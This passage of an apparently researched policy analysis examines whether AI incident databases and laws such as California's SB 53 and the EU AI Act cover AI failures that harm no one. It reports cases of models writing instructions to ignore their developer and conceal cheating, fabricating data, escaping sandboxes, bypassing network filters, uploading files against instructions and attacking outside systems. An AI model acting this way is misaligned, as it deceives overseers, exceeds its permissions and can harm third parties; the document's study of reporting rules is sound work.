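One argument for the threshold is that each entry has to identify who was harmed or nearly harmed, or at least what kind of person or institution. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains how that can bring neglected harms to light. Reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led him to search local coverage for earlier cases, many of which had received little or no attention abroad. The same batch of entries includes people whom police reportedly arrested after a false facial recognition match. Readers would learn very little about either a wrongful arrest or an agent that opened an answer file from a single total that gave them equal weight.

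This is a good reason to keep the two kinds of event apart, but not to exclude the second. A database could put them in separate tiers, as the AIID already does with issues. The argument about editors' time is stronger. Atherton had time to search Kosovo's local news because he was not reading laboratory test results.

The AIID team has little time to spare. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026), a post asking for sponsors, describes a "tight budget" and more than 5,000 reports that the project had collected, annotated by hand and maintained. In June 2026, eDiscovery Today found that the database's list of submitters credited 825 submissions to Atherton, the lead editor, and 157 to the next entry, "Anonymous".

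The database gained 148 incidents from May to July 2026. In Roth and colleagues' experiment alone, agents opened or altered the planted files in about 360 runs. Editors can file a repeated event as a "variant" of a known incident if the system, causes and harms are similar, so they would not need a separate entry for each run. Somebody would still have to read the results and decide what they had in common. CSET's *AI Incident Collection* suggests that reporting rules could leave out small problems, such as a robot vacuum cleaner getting stuck on the stairs.

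Paeth and colleagues' review of more than 750 incidents shows that editing is difficult even with the harm threshold in place. They describe four recurring problems:

- **Timing.** In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the process came into use, or when the harm could be said to have ended.
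- **Repetition.** One translation program or driving system can fail many people in nearly the same way, and the reports often lack the details needed to tell the cases apart.
- **Harm to society.** YouTube's recommendations reportedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result, but it is hard to say which individual viewers this harmed.
- **Missing facts.** Editors rely mainly on public reports, which often omit technical details. Sometimes nobody has the facts, for example because the logs no longer exist.

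Adding failures from training and testing would make repetition and missing facts worse but would barely affect the other two problems. A test has a clear beginning and end, and the tester usually knows which model was tested and has a log of its actions. A developer could describe a contained failure more precisely than anyone can describe the Dutch scandal. But the AIID's editors would have only what the developer chose to publish.

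Harm to the public usually leaves evidence with people other than the developer, such as victims, police officers, judges and regulators. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to prefer primary documents that the public can read, such as court filings and recall reports, and say the strongest records often combine these with independent journalism. For a failure in a private test, the only source may be the company that ran the test. Editors cannot repeat the test, and its results can depend heavily on how the tester counts cheating. METR, for example, reported two very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it counted cheating.

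Editors still need judgement to apply this threshold. Paeth and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to establish whether a harm would have happened without the AI system. They also report that people applying CSET's labels disagreed even after repeated work on the definitions, partly because they had different backgrounds. Deciding whether something "could readily" have caused harm takes the same kind of judgement as applying the OECD's "could plausibly". It is easier, though, because the editor assesses one documented chain of events, whereas under the OECD's wording the editor may have to consider everything that a model might do later.

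The remaining argument is that a failure in a test means the test worked. A car maker that crashes a prototype into a wall has not had a road accident, and a developer that catches its agent deleting simulated files has found a fault where it meant to look for one. Atherton and McGregor do not make this argument explicitly, but they reason similarly about the robot that shuts itself down.

The argument holds if the developer acts on the result. A test that reveals a fault protects nobody if the company releases the model unchanged, and several evaluations, including CheatBench, found cheating in models that were already on sale. A database limited to harm and near harm will record such a fault only after it has hurt or nearly hurt someone. McGregor and colleagues recognised this in 2022 when they argued that people should be able to respond to a known risk before it causes an incident. This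 is a reason to take the issue category seriously, and the threshold's supporters can do so without changing what counts as an incident.

### Other public collections

The AIID's threshold also affects research that uses its data. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the tracker uses language models to classify AIID incident reports under five schemes. Its researchers add information about causes and types of risk but do not collect their own cases. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* page directs anyone reporting a new incident to the AIID. A contained failure that the AIID's editors reject is therefore unlikely to appear in MIT's charts either.

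The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository may be broader, since a system can cause controversy without harming anyone. It also draws on public reports and has a similar shortage of staff. *AI Incident Monitoring*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, describes it as accepting contributions from users but depending heavily on two people.

Some researchers who design reporting systems also define incidents by their effects. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* uses an "effects-based" definition. This agreement counts for less because McGregor and several of his colleagues have also advised the OECD and other bodies on definitions.

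### What developers do not publish

The main objection concerns events that companies keep to themselves. The AIID, like the OECD's monitor, depends on what somebody makes public, so it can miss serious events as well as trivial ones. If a company's internal agent destroyed an employee's work, the harm would be real, but the AIID would have no record of it unless someone disclosed it. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that harms inside private organisations may be underrepresented and warn researchers not to take a lack of records as evidence that nothing happened.

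McGregor had expected companies to help fill this gap. He planned the database as part of a network in which companies and governments would share their own incident data. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he wrote that after eight years the network had not developed as he had hoped, and he blamed much of this on the focus on harm. In the United States and elsewhere, a person suing a company for damages has to prove harm, and a company that writes an honest account of a harm may have to give it to that person's lawyers. Many companies therefore keep what he calls "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, which contain some of the same information without describing anything as an incident.

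His explanation is a problem for the threshold, because the people who know most about AI failures have a legal reason to avoid the category that is most important to the AIID. That reason is weaker for a failure that hurt nobody, since there is no injured person to sue. But a record of such a failure could still damage the company if the same fault later hurt a customer, because it would show that the company had known about the fault.

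The AIID replies that its threshold does not hide harmless failures. Anyone can submit one as an issue, and since 2022 readers have been able to search issues and incidents together. That is a fair answer for failures that a developer or evaluator has published, although 403 reports is a modest number for a category open to every known hazard and vulnerability. It does not help with failures that stay inside a company. McGregor advises companies to collect information about incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn it into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That could make their products safer, but the public would not be able to search the information.

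## The case for requiring developers to report failures that hurt no one

Some people think developers should have to report certain conduct by their models whether or not it causes harm, because outsiders rarely learn of harmless failures any other way.

OpenAI conceded part of this case on 5 September 2026, when it wrote that neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard for how to report misalignment" during training, evaluation and deployment. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints the full statement. OpenAI's agents had taken over wiki sites as improvised message boards, and the company had known for weeks before Reuters reported it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency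 around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). Researchers traced more than 15,000 of the agents' edits on one German-language coding wiki.

The statement also explains why the company had kept quiet. OpenAI had treated misalignment mostly as a research question, to discuss in papers and in the system cards that accompany new models. When its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it followed its procedure for security breaches and disclosed the attack the next day. It had no procedure for misconduct that fell short of a breach. It regarded the wiki edits as similar to misalignment it had already described and, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, as less than a security incident.

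### What OpenAI chose to disclose

Eleven days later, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six cases. Any employee may now flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment staff place it on one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) reports a target of six business days for cases that are ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those involving third parties, have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

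Some of the six cases took place entirely on OpenAI's own systems, and outsiders could not have discovered them without the company's logs. In one, an unreleased model of the Astra family wrote rogue instructions into the summaries it leaves for itself during long tasks, including instructions to ignore messages from its developer and conceal cheating. One read, "You do not answer to corporations or governments." OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In a second case, during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to hide mistakes and invent missing historical data. In a third, models used the company's internal store of software packages to swap questions and answers between training samples that were supposed to be separate.

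In the other three, the models reached the public internet. One searched for exposed API keys, the codes that give access to online services, and then fabricated earnings figures it could not retrieve. Others uploaded files to public hosting sites, in some runs to cite them and in another to let fellow agents open a workbook they had been told to keep local. A stranger who came across one of those files would have had no way to tell that an AI agent had put it there, or why. But outside researchers did find and document the wiki edits, so the claim that only the developer can see a failure is strongest for contained failures.

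Developers do not always notice their own failures quickly. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 25 May 2026 as the date OpenAI discovered an upload that a model had made to obtain a citation. This appears to be the upload that Fried and Sabin date to October 2025. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to notice it and almost four more to disclose it. The company discovered the rogue summaries on 9 August and disclosed them 38 days later.

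Defenders of a reporting duty also argue that these cases are useful to other companies. OpenAI wrote that such examples may help developers whose systems are approaching similar capabilities. In another post, it described a model built to work alone for very long periods, which misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that pre-release evaluations had not captured. Staff paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what they saw, strengthened the safeguards and restored access. Another developer with a similar agent would want to know what the original evaluations had missed.

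OpenAI's framework shows that a company can publish harmless failures within days if it wants to. But the framework is a weak substitute for a legal duty, because OpenAI decides what deserves disclosure and can change the rules, and no other developer has to follow them. The Business Times reports that the company acknowledged some earlier incidents only after third parties had made them public. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot have also reported similar incidents months after they happened. OpenAI says it is working on ways to report such cases to the US government.

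### California's deception clause

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires developers of the largest models to report any "critical safety incident", which it defines in four clauses. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text.

| Clause | Event | Harm needed |
|---|---|---|
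| Model weights | Unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their alteration or removal | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | A "catastrophic risk" materialises | Yes, though damage to property can be enough |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of the model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | The model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None |

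A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

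Most contained failures fall outside the clauses on weights, catastrophe and loss of control because they cause no harm. The deception clause does not require harm, but it applies only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer that subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

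OpenAI's six cases show how much these conditions exclude. A model that fabricates earnings figures deceives the user but not necessarily the developer. Agents that upload a workbook against instructions break a rule, but they deceive nobody unless they disguise the upload. The package store is harder to classify, because the agents got round a control that kept training samples apart, but perhaps without deceiving anyone. The rogue summaries come closest to meeting the conditions. They contained instructions for the model to ignore its developer and conceal its cheating, and they arose in training, where OpenAI was not testing for that behaviour.

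Even then, OpenAI would have to decide whether 27 summaries demonstrated a materially higher risk of a catastrophe, and the Act does not define "materially". Suppose the company estimated the yearly chance of a catastrophe involving the model at 1 in 100,000 before it found the summaries and 2 in 100,000 afterwards. Lawyers could disagree about whether that increase is material, because the risk would have doubled but risen by only 1 in 100,000, and in practice no developer can measure such probabilities.

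The exemption for evaluations covers most of the experiments on cheating. Roth and colleagues planted answer files to see whether agents would open them, so an agent that lied about opening them would be showing the behavior the test was designed to reveal. But the exemption applies only to evaluations designed to elicit such deception. A developer could not rely on it if a model disabled its monitoring during an ordinary programming test.

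The Act can cover a model that is not on sale. It defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later reinforcement learning. A model early in its first training run might therefore not qualify yet, but one that had passed the threshold and moved on to reinforcement learning would. The reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

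A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the Act sets no penalty for them.

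The reports are not public. The Act exempts them from California's public records law, although officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. If OpenAI judged that the rogue summaries met the definition, its report was due by 24 August 2026, more than three weeks before the company told the public. Because of the exemption, outsiders cannot check whether it filed one.

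### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 was broader than California's, covering a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Legislators have since amended the Act to follow California's much more closely, so a contained failure would probably be reportable in New York only if it involved the same kind of deception. The main difference is New York's shorter deadline, which gives developers 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

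The EU's AI Act excludes most failures before release. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models until someone places them on the market or puts them into service. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, so the Act covers a company trying out an unreleased system on members of the public, but not an agent misbehaving in a sandbox before release.

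The definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) also excludes nearly all harmless failures after release. An incident or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only the fundamental rights criterion can apply without a measurable injury. If a developer tested a model already on sale and caught it deleting simulated files, Article 2(8) would no longer exempt the developer, but there would still be no serious incident to report.

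Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

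The Code's five-day category includes a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems. California would require a report of that event only if it caused death or injury, or if the model had also deceived its developer in the way the deception clause describes, so the Code is stricter in this one respect. But OpenAI did not regard the wiki edits as a security incident, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, pointed out that the Code, which OpenAI has signed, sets no deadline for an event of that kind.

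| Rules | Is a contained failure reportable? | Recipient | Deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if the model deceived its developer and the catastrophic risk materially increased | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours in an emergency | No, apart from a yearly anonymised summary |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Probably as in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No, apart from the office's yearly report |
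| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No, unless it leads to a serious incident | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 2 to 15 days under the Code | No duty to publish |
| OpenAI's own framework | Yes, if OpenAI decides to disclose it | Everyone | 6 or 12 business days, none for complex cases | Yes |

The legal duties cover very few harmless failures, and officials receive the reports in confidence. OpenAI's voluntary framework can cover any harmless failure, and the public can read the results, but OpenAI does not have to apply it to a case that would embarrass the company.

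### Triggers that do not depend on harm

Researchers have proposed ways to widen the legal duty. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists the "level of risk materialization", or how far a danger must progress before a report is due, as one of seven choices in designing a reporting system. Others include who reports to whom, whether reporting is compulsory and whether reporters stay anonymous. These choices affect one another. For example, a government can make reporting harmless events more acceptable to companies by keeping the reports confidential, but it may receive fewer reports if it publishes them all.

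In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) focus on the contents of a report. They define incidents by harm, but their account of what an investigator needs also applies to a failure that hurt nobody. They sort causes into those in the system (such as its training data), those in its surroundings (such as a malicious instruction on a web page) and those in the agent's handling of the task (such as misreading a request). To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the agent's tools. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep this material and give it to investigators on request.

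Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, go furthest towards replacing harm as the trigger for reporting. They argue that a report should come before any harm when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting damage. They model this on the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill.

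They turned this into eight tests, applied in order, that sort each event into "escalate", "alert" or "discard". After checking that AI helped cause the event and that no exclusion applies, an assessor asks whether it involved help with a weapon of mass destruction, the removal of model weights or a loss of developer control. If it did, the event is escalated whether or not it caused harm. The later tests cover whether the event shares a cause with earlier ones, the type and severity of harm, effects across borders, and finally whether a near miss revealed a fault that other systems may share.

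If the sequence were applied to OpenAI's rogue summaries, the result would depend on whether instructions to ignore the developer amount to a loss of control. If they do, the case escalates immediately. If not, the 27 summaries could still count as a cluster with a common cause, but they would score zero for harm. They would then go to the test for averted events, which would probably lead to an alert if harm had been close and a discard if it had not.

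Gomez and colleagues tried their tests on ten incidents. Two of these, a misaligned autonomous agent and an exposed database on a platform for agents, involved loss of control or a security flaw but no severe harm, and both were classed as alerts. An alleged plot to use ricin, which Gomez and colleagues class as a near miss, was discarded. The trial checked whether the tests give clear answers, but it could not check whether those answers are right because there was no independent list of events that deserved escalation. The tests are also meant to identify events that need international coordination, which is a higher bar than the one for reporting to a national regulator.

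They found that among the reporting triggers in California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, only SB 53's deception clause applies without confirmed harm. For stolen weights, they quote the definition in SB 53's whistleblower section, under which property damage is enough. The definition that governs developers' reports requires death or bodily injury, so the gap is slightly wider than they describe.

Their proposal is also narrower than supporters of the broadest duty want. Gomez and colleagues write that internal evaluations may reveal a danger before release, but that the question of escalation arises when it appears "in production use". If a model helped a tester with a weapon design during a safety evaluation, that would probably not trigger their rule, even though the developer would have learned the same thing about the model as if it had happened in production.

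### Vague triggers

The smallpox rule works partly because a laboratory can confirm smallpox, but no comparable test exists for deception by a model. Staff may disagree about whether an agent that left an error out of its final report was concealing it or just summarising badly. Deciding whether the behaviour "materially increased catastrophic risk" then also requires a forecast. A company facing a penalty of up to $1 million could reasonably read the phrase narrowly, while another might report everything and make the few important reports hard to find.

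Gomez and colleagues find the same problem in the EU's definition, which sets no measurable threshold for "serious harm" to health. California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are easy to apply but would miss a breach that affected 10,000 users and caused documented psychological harm. EU rules on computer failures at financial firms use several more moderate thresholds, such as an outage of more than 24 hours or 100,000 affected clients.

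Contained failures affect no clients, so a clearer rule would have to list reportable acts instead of counting the clients affected. A regulator could require a report whenever an agent switches off its monitoring, uses credentials that nobody gave it, communicates across a barrier meant to isolate it, or writes instructions to conceal its conduct. Staff could check logs for each of these acts without estimating the chance of a disaster. The list would go out of date as models found new ways to misbehave, and it would cover some trivial events, but a company would know in advance what it had to report. OpenAI has said it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

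### A reason to look less hard

A developer can report only the failures it finds. Suppose a company's agents try to deceive their monitors 20 times in a year. If its monitoring catches 10% of attempts, the company would file about two reports. If the monitoring improves to catch 90%, the company would file about 18 and look nine times worse, though its models behave the same. California's reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, so it never starts for an incident the developer doesn't discover.

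SB 53 partly addresses this objection. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they identify critical safety incidents and how they manage the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. A company that does not follow its own framework faces the same penalty as one that fails to report. The exemption for evaluations also helps, because a company can test for deception as aggressively as it likes without having to report what the tests provoke. But each company writes its own framework, and can comply with only modest monitoring if the framework promises no more.

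Confidentiality reduces the penalty for searching hard for failures, because customers and competitors never see how many a developer finds. The fear of lawsuits that McGregor described is harder to remove. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests, but it does not bar a court from ordering a company to hand over its own copy if the same fault later injures someone. Some reporting systems in aviation and other industries protect people from punishment when they report their own mistakes. A government could offer AI developers similar protection for harmless failures while leaving them liable for any later harm, though victims might object that the developer had already admitted knowing about the fault.

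### Security weaknesses and staff who speak up

Attackers can learn how to get round a control from a useful account of how an agent did it, and so can the next model trained on the public internet. OpenAI's framework allows for this risk by letting security and legal obligations delay the publication of details. In California, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety and a developer's security before passing a report on, and must restrict reports about internal use to staff who need them.

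A regulator that receives a confidential report can act on it, but other developers will learn only what appears in the yearly summary. Because there are few frontier developers, a summary vague enough to hide which company filed the report might be too vague to help engineers. If developers filed confidential reports promptly and published them after fixing the weakness, they would avoid much of this problem. Software companies already handle security flaws in a similar way. Neither California's law nor the EU's requires developers to publish after the fix.

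Without reports, a regulator has little way of knowing which security controls are failing. Some security experts doubt that reports are the main need, and their view supports better controls. Fried and Sabin cite the view that basic security controls could have prevented many of the recent incidents. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, partly agreed, and blamed a combination of inadequate controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected.

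Any duty to report also depends on employees willing to speak up when their company fails to report. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. But these protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who noticed the same misconduct would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected violations of the law.

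Legal protection for employees who report failures is therefore about as narrow as the deception clause. A developer that fails to report a deception meeting the definition breaks the law, and a safety employee who tells the Attorney General is protected. If the failure is harmless and falls just outside the definition, the employee is protected only with reasonable cause to believe there is a substantial danger. Otherwise the employee depends on company rules. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages staff to report misconduct even if they are unsure that it qualifies. Under the company's September framework, employees can appeal to senior leadership if the company declines to disclose their case, but no one outside OpenAI reviews that decision.

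## Is a failure caught by a safeguard a near miss?

Suppose an agent in training tries to break into another company's server, and the developer's network filter blocks the connection. Under the OECD's definitions, this can be a hazard, since the agent's conduct could plausibly have led to an incident. Editors at the AI Incident Database would usually not record this as a near harm, because the safeguard worked as designed. California's SB 53 would require a report only if the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

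The OECD and the AIID differ here because Atherton and McGregor count an event as a near harm only if whatever prevented the harm was "independent of the system", while Perset and Aranda set no such condition for a near miss.

The AIID's condition keeps routine blocks from overwhelming the record. A large company's firewall can block thousands of connections a day, and if each one counted as a close call, the companies with the best filters would appear to have the most. But the condition can also exclude events in which several safeguards failed and only the last one held.

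### Layers of protection

Safety engineers rarely rely on a single safeguard. A chemical plant may have a pressure valve, an alarm, trained operators and a blast wall. The psychologist James Reason compared such layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. An event that gets through two layers before the third stops it hurts nobody, but it shows where the first two have holes.

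An invented example shows how much information a record can lose by leaving out failures that a safeguard caught. Suppose a developer has three layers of safeguards, each of which misses 1 dangerous action in 10. Out of 100 dangerous actions, about 10 get past the first layer and one gets past the second. The chance that none of the 100 causes harm is about 90%. If the second layer shares the first's blind spot and misses 6 in 10 of the actions that reach it, the chance of no harm is still about 55%. The developer could therefore learn very little from the absence of harm about whether the second layer worked. A record of actions that reached the third layer would show about six instead of one.

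A blocked action can also warn that a later one may succeed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, and the model then found a way round the scanner. Treating the blocked attempt only as a success for the scanner would have meant missing the warning.

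The barrier argument is strongest when an event gets past at least one safeguard. If the first safeguard stops an action, the event shows something about the model's tendencies but doesn't reveal a gap in the safeguards. The AIID's wording partly allows for this distinction, because a safeguard that failed was not "functioning as designed", even if a later one worked. But Atherton and McGregor's example, the robot that shuts itself down, involves only one safeguard.

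### Two failures at OpenAI

OpenAI's account of its long-running model, published on 20 July 2026, includes an event in which the sandbox failed and no other safeguard stopped the model in time. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. It had been told to post results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions ask for submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the result publicly.

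OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it. Six successive records, which took the benchmark from 3,030 steps to 2,890, cite the model's post. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 set one of them during a test by Prime Intellect. OpenAI therefore could not undo the disclosure, though it did not report that the disclosure had harmed it. Because the instructions conflicted, the model's choice of where to post is easier to excuse than its escape from the sandbox.

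In the September event, an agent got past some layers of safeguards but not others. The agent was working on a search task in a training run on 20 September, according to OpenAI's account, which Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes at length. It had to find information about a person from a set of clues, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. When its searches failed, it guessed that the question came from a public benchmark and looked through a stored copy of the benchmark for the answer. Then it began testing its network access.

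One control blocked a direct request to a public chatbot, but a gap in another let the agent's questions through. After a successful trial, the agent sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked for ways to reach the wider web.

According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

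OpenAI wrote that its safety case, the argument that the training was safe to run, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. The second was right, but monitoring was of limited use without a prompt shutdown. The reward signal also correctly penalised the behaviour, but it could only do so afterwards, as with the cleaning robot and its wet mop.

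OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access. It called the event "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones but an important signal, because it was the first since the company strengthened its security after the Hugging Face attack. This is a barrier argument, and OpenAI acted on it by pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

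The event caused no known harm. But Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, cautioned that there may have been other recent lapses. The research firm Transluce had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI had not replied to requests for comment.

### Could this event have hurt someone, or could the behaviour?

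The phrase "could have led to harm" combines two questions, whether the event itself could have hurt someone and whether the same behaviour would hurt someone in a different setting.

To judge the event, an assessor can keep the agent's actions the same, change one circumstance that might easily have been different, and ask whether anyone would then have suffered a loss. For example, OpenAI's July account describes a replay of earlier sessions, run to test new safeguards, in which the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out and never ran. On a real machine with other people's work on it, a slightly faster response could have let the command run and destroy that work.

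The AIID's rule does not fit this case well. No person intervened, and the timeout was not a safeguard against shutting down other processes. It happened because the machine was clogged, partly by processes the model itself had started, so what prevented the damage was hardly independent of the system. Most people would still call this a near miss, because only luck prevented the damage.

The circling boat in CoastRunners was not a near miss if the question is whether the event itself could have caused harm. The boat existed only in a video game, so no change in circumstances could have injured anyone. It may count as a near miss if the question is whether the same behaviour could cause harm elsewhere, depending on what "the same behaviour" means. The agent could only play that game, so nobody could have put it in charge of a ferry. But the designers' mistake of rewarding the wrong thing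 could cause damage if they repeated it with a real boat.

The link is closer for a language model, because the developer may sell the same model that cheated in the test, or a later version, and customers may give it access to real files. But tests only approximate customers' use, and even OpenAI's replays could not reproduce the original sessions exactly.

The disagreement over safeguards is partly about which circumstances an assessor may imagine being different. Under the AIID's rule, an editor can imagine that the worker who cut the robot's power was out of the room, but not normally that the robot's built-in shutdown failed. The OECD's wording allows both. It is reasonable to imagine a safeguard failing if there is evidence that it does fail, and the events of 20 September are such evidence for OpenAI's network controls.

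Record-keepers could settle the matter by defining near misses and dangerous tendencies separately. A near miss could be "an event that would have caused one of the listed harms if one circumstance, including the performance of a safeguard, had been different". A dangerous tendency could be "behaviour, observed in repeated trials, that would cause one of the listed harms in a setting where people use the system or its developer plans for them to use it". The boat would meet neither definition. The deletion in Gray Swan's simulated file store might count as a dangerous tendency if the agent repeated it often enough.

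### Six cases under the existing rules

The table applies the current definitions to six cases. The outage is an invented case in which an agent in testing disables systems that its developer's staff use. The intrusion is the attack on Hugging Face. "Contestable" marks a cell where careful readers could disagree.

| Case | OECD incident | OECD hazard | AIID incident or near harm | AIID issue | Reportable under SB 53 |
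|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat circles in a simulator | No. Nobody could lose anything. | **Contestable.** No real boat was at risk, but a similar reward could misdirect one. | No. Nobody was in danger. | **Contestable.** It illustrates a hazard, but editors normally leave out failures that stay in testing. | No. The agent was far too small for the law to cover and deceived nobody. |
| Model finds a benchmark's answer key | No. A false score does no harm by itself. | **Contestable.** The score could mislead a decision about safeguards, but by a long route. | No, unless somebody relied on the score and suffered a loss. | **Contestable.** A study of many runs fits better than a single run. | No. Taking an answer is not in itself deception to subvert the developer's controls. |
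| OpenAI model posts to public GitHub | **Contestable.** OpenAI lost control of an unpublished result, which may or may not be harm to property. | Yes, unless it is already an incident. The next post could contain somebody's private data. | **Contestable.** The only candidate for a harmed party is OpenAI, which reported no loss. | Yes, if editors find no qualifying event. It documents a hazard. | No. OpenAI's account describes a broken instruction and a sandbox escape, but no deception of staff. |
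| OpenAI agent gets past a network filter | No. OpenAI reported no loss to anyone. | Yes. An agent with a more dangerous task could have used the same gap to do damage. | No. The questions it sent put nobody in credible danger. | Yes. It documents a weakness without a harmful event. | **Contestable.** The agent defeated a control, but it is doubtful that it deceived anyone or that the risk of catastrophe rose materially. |
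| Agent causes an outage of its developer's own systems | **Contestable.** The developer lost time and money, and the definition does not exclude developers. | Yes, unless it is already an incident. A similar fault could disable systems that customers use. | **Contestable.** Editors presume that downtime is out of scope, but staff may have lost work. | **Contestable.** Routine downtime is no hazard, but an agent that causes it may be. | No. It injured nobody and involved no deception. |
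| Agents break into another company | Yes. The victim has to pay for investigation and repair. | No. The harm is actual, so the event is an incident instead. | Yes. An identifiable outside party suffered a loss. | No. Editors would file it as an incident. | **Contestable.** Without an injury or a catastrophe, it depends on whether the agents deceived their developer. |

Eleven of the 30 cells are contestable. Whether the GitHub post and the outage count as incidents for the OECD or the AIID depends mostly on whether a developer can be the victim of its own model. Whether the boat and the answer key count as hazards depends on whether "could plausibly lead to" refers to the event or the behaviour. The contestable cells for SB 53 depend on the meaning of deception, and those for AIID issues depend on how much material the editors want to include.

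The AIID's safeguard rule does not determine the outcome of any of the six cases. One might expect it to matter in the network-filter case, but that event does not qualify because nobody was close to harm, regardless of which safeguard stopped it. The rule matters when an agent aims at a real target, as in the blocked attack at the start of this section. Developers have little reason to publicise attacks that their own filters blocked, so there may have been few public cases for the rule to exclude.

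### Can a developer be its own victim?

According to OpenAI's technical report on the July attack, the company's models exploited weaknesses in both its internal research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. A rule that ignores harm to the developer would record only the break-in at Hugging Face, although the same agents exploited both sets of systems during one test.

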